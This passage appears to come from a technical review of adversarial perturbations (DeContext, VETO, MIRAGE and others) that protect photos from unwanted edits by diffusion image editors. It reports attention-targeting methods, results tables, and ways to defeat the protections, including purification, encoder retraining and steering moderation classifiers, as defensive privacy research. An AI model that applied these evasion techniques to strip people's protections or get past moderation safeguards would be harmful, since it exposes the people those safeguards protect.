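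In *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (July 2026), Wang, Lyu and colleagues found weaker transfer to the newer generators. They computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that make a fine-tuned model's portraits score badly with networks trained to predict which pictures people like. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, the portraits' average similarity to the real person fell from 0.50 to 0.12 on version 2.1 and from 0.45 to 0.003 on version 1.5. Random noise with a slightly higher LPIPS only lowered it to 0.48 on version 2.1.

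On Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the similarity was still 0.34 and 0.38. There are no unprotected scores for these two models, but two other protections scored almost the same, at 0.35 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.40 on FLUX. The same three methods ranged from 0.003 to 0.149 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Since their scores are so much closer together on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the perturbations probably have little effect on those models.

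Wang and colleagues suggest that the change from U-Nets to transformers weakened transfer, because the two kinds of denoiser have less similar gradients and features. They didn't test this, and the encoders changed too. In Park and colleagues' test, three older protections also failed on SDXL, which has a new encoder but still uses a U-Net, so transfer can fail without a new type of denoiser.

### Turning attention away from the photo

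Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first applied the usual search to FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier editor that also works by reference. Raising the denoiser's training loss produced some blur and odd lighting but left the face recognisable. A face recogniser's similarity score for one set of portraits fell only from 0.79 to 0.68. They then switched off the model's attention from the canvas tokens to the photo, and the resulting picture followed the text prompt alone. This showed that the person's appearance reaches the new picture through that attention.

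An owner can't switch off anything inside a stranger's editor, so DeContext looks for a perturbation with a similar effect. Let r be the average share of attention that canvas tokens give to the photo. The search is

maximise 1 − r over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The search samples from 60 example instructions to cover unknown ones. It concentrates on the noisiest denoising steps and the layers where canvas tokens attend most to the photo. In one test, the similarity was 0.13 when the search targeted those layers and 0.52 when it targeted the transformer's first layers.

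On the same portraits, DeContext lowered the similarity from 0.79 to 0.12. A detector still found a face in every picture, so the editor was producing portraits of someone else. The result varied with the instruction. For "Make this person very angry", the similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.07, but for an instruction to show the person looking at a mirror, it fell only from 0.72 to 0.36. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 26/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With half that budget, the similarity on the main test was 0.36.

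DeContext also lowered similarity by an average of more than 80% on a second editor, Step1X-Edit. Shen and colleagues describe this as applying their method to the new editor, and they leave black-box transfer to future work. The result therefore doesn't show that a perturbation computed on one editor works on the other.

### Spreading attention over the photo

VETO leaves the canvas free to attend to the photo but tries to make that attention indiscriminate. It maximises entropy, which here measures how evenly a token spreads its attention:

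H = −(the sum of Aᵢⱼ ln Aᵢⱼ over all tokens i in one picture and j in the other)

VETO adds up the entropy in both directions, from canvas to photo and from photo to canvas.

Suppose a photo has only two tokens, a dark eye with the value 1 and a pale cheek with the value 0. A canvas token that should copy the eye gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so it receives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Another canvas token that should copy the cheek reverses the weights and receives 0.05. If a perturbation makes all the weights 0.5, both canvas tokens receive 0.5. They draw as much from the photo as before, but lose the difference between eye and cheek. The entropy of each token's weights rises from 0.20 to 0.69, the maximum for two tokens.

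In a real editor, canvas tokens also attend to the instruction and to one another. Say a canvas token gives the photo 0.4 of its attention, divided into 0.38 for the eye and 0.02 for the cheek. DeContext might reduce these to 0.095 and 0.005. The token then gets a quarter as much from the photo, but the eye still counts 19 times as much as the cheek, and later layers may be able to use that. VETO would prefer 0.2 and 0.2. Grebe and colleagues write the entropy of one token's attention to the photo as

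H = m × H(q) − m ln m

where m is the total attention to the photo and q its division among the photo's tokens. The original weights give 0.45, VETO's preferred weights 0.64, and DeContext's 0.25. The two methods therefore pull the total amount of attention in opposite directions.

### Results on two editors

Grebe and colleagues tested VETO on FLUX.2, which has 32 billion parameters, and FIBO-Edit, an unrelated editor with 8 billion. Their 300 tasks used synthetic pictures. Half changed something within the original scene, and half moved the subject to a new one. The tasks included harmless edits, defamation and graphic violence. The table gives edit success rates, as judged by Gemini. Each protection was computed on the same editor it was tested on.

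| Protection | FLUX.2, same scene (4/255) | FLUX.2, new scene (4/255) | FIBO-Edit, same scene (12/255) | FIBO-Edit, new scene (12/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.3% | 48.7% |
| PhotoGuard | 58.0% | 38.7% | 56.0% | 35.3% |
| EditShield | 26.0% | 23.3% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| DeContext | 58.7% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 29.3% |
| VETO | 0.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 14.7% |

VETO was not compared with random noise, but the other protections show that a change of roughly this size doesn't by itself stop FLUX.2. VETO also lowered the success rate of edits on 40 real photographs from 75% to 2.5%. A stranger can retry an edit with new starting noise. When Grebe and colleagues allowed five attempts at each of the 300 tasks, at least one attempt succeeded on 7.3% of them, up from 3.3% with a single attempt.

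The encoder attacks, PhotoGuard and EditShield, worked much better on FLUX.2 than on FIBO-Edit. EditShield cut FLUX.2's success rate on new scenes by almost three quarters, but hardly affected FIBO-Edit even when given three times the budget. At 32/255, a plainly visible change, FIBO-Edit's success rate on new scenes was still 28.0% against PhotoGuard and 24.7% against EditShield. Both attacks used each editor's own encoder, so a mismatch between surrogate and target can't explain the difference.

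One possible reason is that FIBO-Edit also receives a detailed description of the photo, written by a separate vision-language model. An encoder attack can spoil the latent while leaving that description largely correct. Grebe and colleagues suggest that the description gives later layers another cue for finding details in the photo, though they didn't isolate its effect. FIBO-Edit's encoder might also amplify small changes less.

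VETO's advantage over DeContext on FLUX.2 comes only partly from maximising entropy. When Grebe and colleagues kept the rest of VETO but had it reduce attention to the photo, as DeContext does, the success rate was 11.3% within the same scene and 5.3% for new scenes. The new-scene rate is slightly better than VETO's own and far below the 66.0% of the complete DeContext method, so VETO's other choices must explain most of that gap.

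The canvas used during the search is one of them. DeContext uses pure noise. VETO mixes noise into the latent of the protected photo:

canvas = (1 − t) × E(x + δ) + t × noise

This resembles a partly finished edit, and it lets the gradient reach the photo's pixels through the canvas. Going back to pure noise raised the overall success rate by 14 percentage points on FLUX.2 but only 2 on FIBO-Edit. VETO also needs no sample instructions because it leaves the instruction empty.

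The comparison was somewhat unfair to DeContext, which ran for 100 rounds instead of the 800 its developers used. In a smaller test on 30 pictures, with 800 rounds and a budget of 4/255, 46.7% of edits on FLUX.2 succeeded with DeContext and 6.7% with VETO. DeContext is more competitive on FIBO-Edit, where 9.0% of edits succeeded with it and 9.7% with VETO on another set of 300 tasks at a budget of 12/255.

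### Transfer within the FLUX.2 family

People who run an open editor themselves often use a modified version. To test whether protection carries over between versions, Grebe and colleagues computed perturbations on a copy of FLUX.2 compressed to 4 bits per weight, then gave the same protected pictures to four other versions.

| Version of FLUX.2 | Edit success, unprotected | Edit success, VETO |
|---|---|---|
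| Compressed to 4 bits (surrogate) | 81.0% | 3.3% |
| Full precision | 76.7% | 6.0% |
| Turbo, trained to need fewer steps | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Berthe Morisot's style | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| Klein, a smaller model | 70.0% | 4.3% |

The perturbations kept almost all of their effect, even with a budget of 4/255. The Turbo and Morisot versions are small modifications of the same network, so good transfer to them is unsurprising. The result on Klein is more informative because Klein has only 4 billion parameters and isn't a direct descendant of the surrogate. It probably shares the larger model's encoder, as members of a family usually do, and it may have learned similar attention patterns from similar training. The test can't separate these explanations, but the result fits the earlier finding that perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 still worked on 2.1.

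Covering FIBO-Edit as well required access to both editors. Grebe and colleagues computed a gradient g₁ on FLUX.2 and g₂ on FIBO-Edit, divided each by its average size, and followed the mean:

g = ½ × ( g₁ / average size of g₁ + g₂ / average size of g₂ )

Without the division, an editor whose gradient was 100 times as large as the other's would determine nearly every sign, and the other would have almost no effect on the search.

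At 8/255, one protected picture lowered the success rate to 1.0% on FLUX.2 and to 22.3% on FIBO-Edit, where the rate without protection was 58.0%. At 12/255 with twice as many rounds, the rates were 1.7% and 7.7%. A perturbation computed on FIBO-Edit alone at the same budget gave a rate of 10.0%, so sharing the budget between two editors didn't noticeably weaken the protection. The wider coverage makes the change to the picture more visible, with an LPIPS of 0.26, compared with 0.05 for a cloak at 4/255 that covers only FLUX.2.

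These results don't show transfer between the two editors, since the search had access to both. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports testing an unchanged FLUX.2 cloak on FIBO-Edit, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations computed on several classifiers at once work better on a new one, but this paper has no equivalent test with a third editor.

### After cropping, compression and purification

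At the small budget, VETO's perturbations work well on untouched files but are fragile when the files are processed. The next table gives the success rate of FLUX.2's edits as a percentage of the rate for unprotected pictures processed in the same way, so 100% means no protection is left. To find the "robust" versions, VETO averages the objective over the original photo and randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies of it. In the last column, a diffusion model redrew the picture before editing.

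| Protection | LPIPS | Unprocessed | Cropped | JPEG | JPEG and resized | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO, 4/255 | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 102% | 98% |
| VETO, robust, 8/255 | 0.19 | 3% | 30% | 49% | 55% | 94% |
| VETO, robust, 16/255 | 0.42 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 16% | 53% |
| DeContext, robust, 32/255 | 0.27 | 36% | 42% | 43% | 50% | 67% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, and cropping shifts the perturbation relative to the encoder's patches. Optimising the perturbation over altered copies of the picture favours patterns that survive such changes, but those patterns have to alter the picture more.

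Even the robust version at 8/255 loses more than half its effect after compression and resizing. Its LPIPS of 0.19 is close to 0.2, a limit that only about a third of the artists in the Glaze survey would accept. The version that survives compression and resizing well is far more visible. Purification by redrawing is even harder to resist, as it was for the protections computed on Stable Diffusion.

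No cloak can stop an editor from drawing what the text already specifies. If a user asks for a wine glass, FLUX.2 can draw one even when VETO protects the reference picture of the glass. But a few words can't specify a private person's face, so the editor needs the photo. Public figures may get less protection, since a model may have learned their faces in training.

### Models trained to respond to a cloak

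A model's developer could avoid the transfer problem by training the model to respond to a known perturbation. *GuardDoor* (2025) does this by fine-tuning the encoder and decoder so that a protected picture comes out as a chosen pattern, while ordinary pictures come out normally. This can stop someone who uses the model as released, but a person with the weights can try to train the response away, and the method doesn't work on models whose developers haven't taken part.

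In October 2026, Kang, Park and Ahn tested that second weakness in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn pictures protected by a very faint version of Mist into high-contrast patterns. They measured protection by the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and unprotected pictures, which rose from 0.225 with the original model to 0.751 after the training.

They then retrained the encoder to represent protected pictures correctly. The score fell below 0.225 after one pass through the retraining data and was 0.118 after 20. The retraining therefore removed the new response and about half the effect that Mist has on the original model. Peng and colleagues had already used a similar change to the autoencoder to undo nine ordinary cloaks.

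Kang and colleagues made the response harder to remove by simulating such retraining while building the protection, and rewarding weights that still responded to cloaks afterwards. Simulating only a few updates didn't help, because the direction of a longer attack gradually changes. When they simulated a longer attack, the score was 0.743 at release and still 0.622 after 20 passes of retraining.

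However, the protection makes the model worse for everyone. Compared with the original autoencoder's output, unprotected pictures had a PSNR of 25.7 decibels, down from 30.9 with the ordinary protective training, which means a typical error of about 13 steps out of 255 instead of 7. A second run kept less of the protection, with a score of 0.495, and nobody adapted the attack to this defence. Kang and colleagues call their result a delay on a single consumer graphics card, "not security".

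They also assume that nobody can obtain an unprotected copy of the modified parts. But the original encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 are available to anyone, and swapping them in removes the protection without any training. The approach is therefore more plausible for a model that its developer has released only in protected form. Even then, people who already published pictures with other cloaks would need the developer to support those cloaks too.

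### Making a hosted service refuse

Commercial services such as GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok check pictures for forbidden content before editing them. *MIRAGE* targets this check with a perturbation that leaves a photo looking ordinary to a person but causes the service's moderation system to flag it as forbidden. The service then refuses to edit the photo, whatever the instruction.

As in the decoy attacks on AI assistants, the search moves the photo's features on several public encoders towards those of other content. In this case, that content is examples of what the services forbid. The surrogates are mostly versions of CLIP, plus other image encoders and open moderation models. Moderation is an easier target than image generation because the perturbation only has to cause a refusal. The developers also argue that companies accept some false alarms to reduce their legal risk.

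In tests that ended in June 2026, the commercial services refused more than 88% of pictures protected with a budget of 16/255, and GPT-Image refused nearly all of them. PhotoGuard, BlurGuard and TDAE, a protection designed to transfer, were computed on FLUX.2 Klein and spoiled edits on that model, but they rarely prevented the services from producing clean edits. A change of this size therefore doesn't normally trigger a refusal.

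MIRAGE survives ordinary processing much better than VETO. Blurring, JPEG compression and resizing had no measurable effect. The lowest refusal rate in these tests was about 72%, for GPT-Image after a crop like those in social media previews. The search for a perturbation includes altered copies of the picture, and it compares both the whole picture and close-up parts of it to the forbidden content. Adding the close-up parts raised Grok's refusal rate at 8/255 from 17% to 75%.

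More determined people can still get around this protection. After a local copy of FLUX.2 Klein redrew the protected pictures, GPT-Image refused only about 56% of them. Using public encoders to move the pictures away from forbidden content lowered the refusal rate to 12.5% on Gemini and Grok, but it also damaged the pictures. Providers can also change their moderation without notice, and a social network that scans uploads in a similar way might block the owner's own post.

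MIRAGE is therefore most useful against someone who uploads a photo to a commercial service without special preparation. An open editor running on a person's own computer has no moderation step for MIRAGE to trigger. VETO is designed for these local editors, but it needs the editor's weights, which commercial services don't release.
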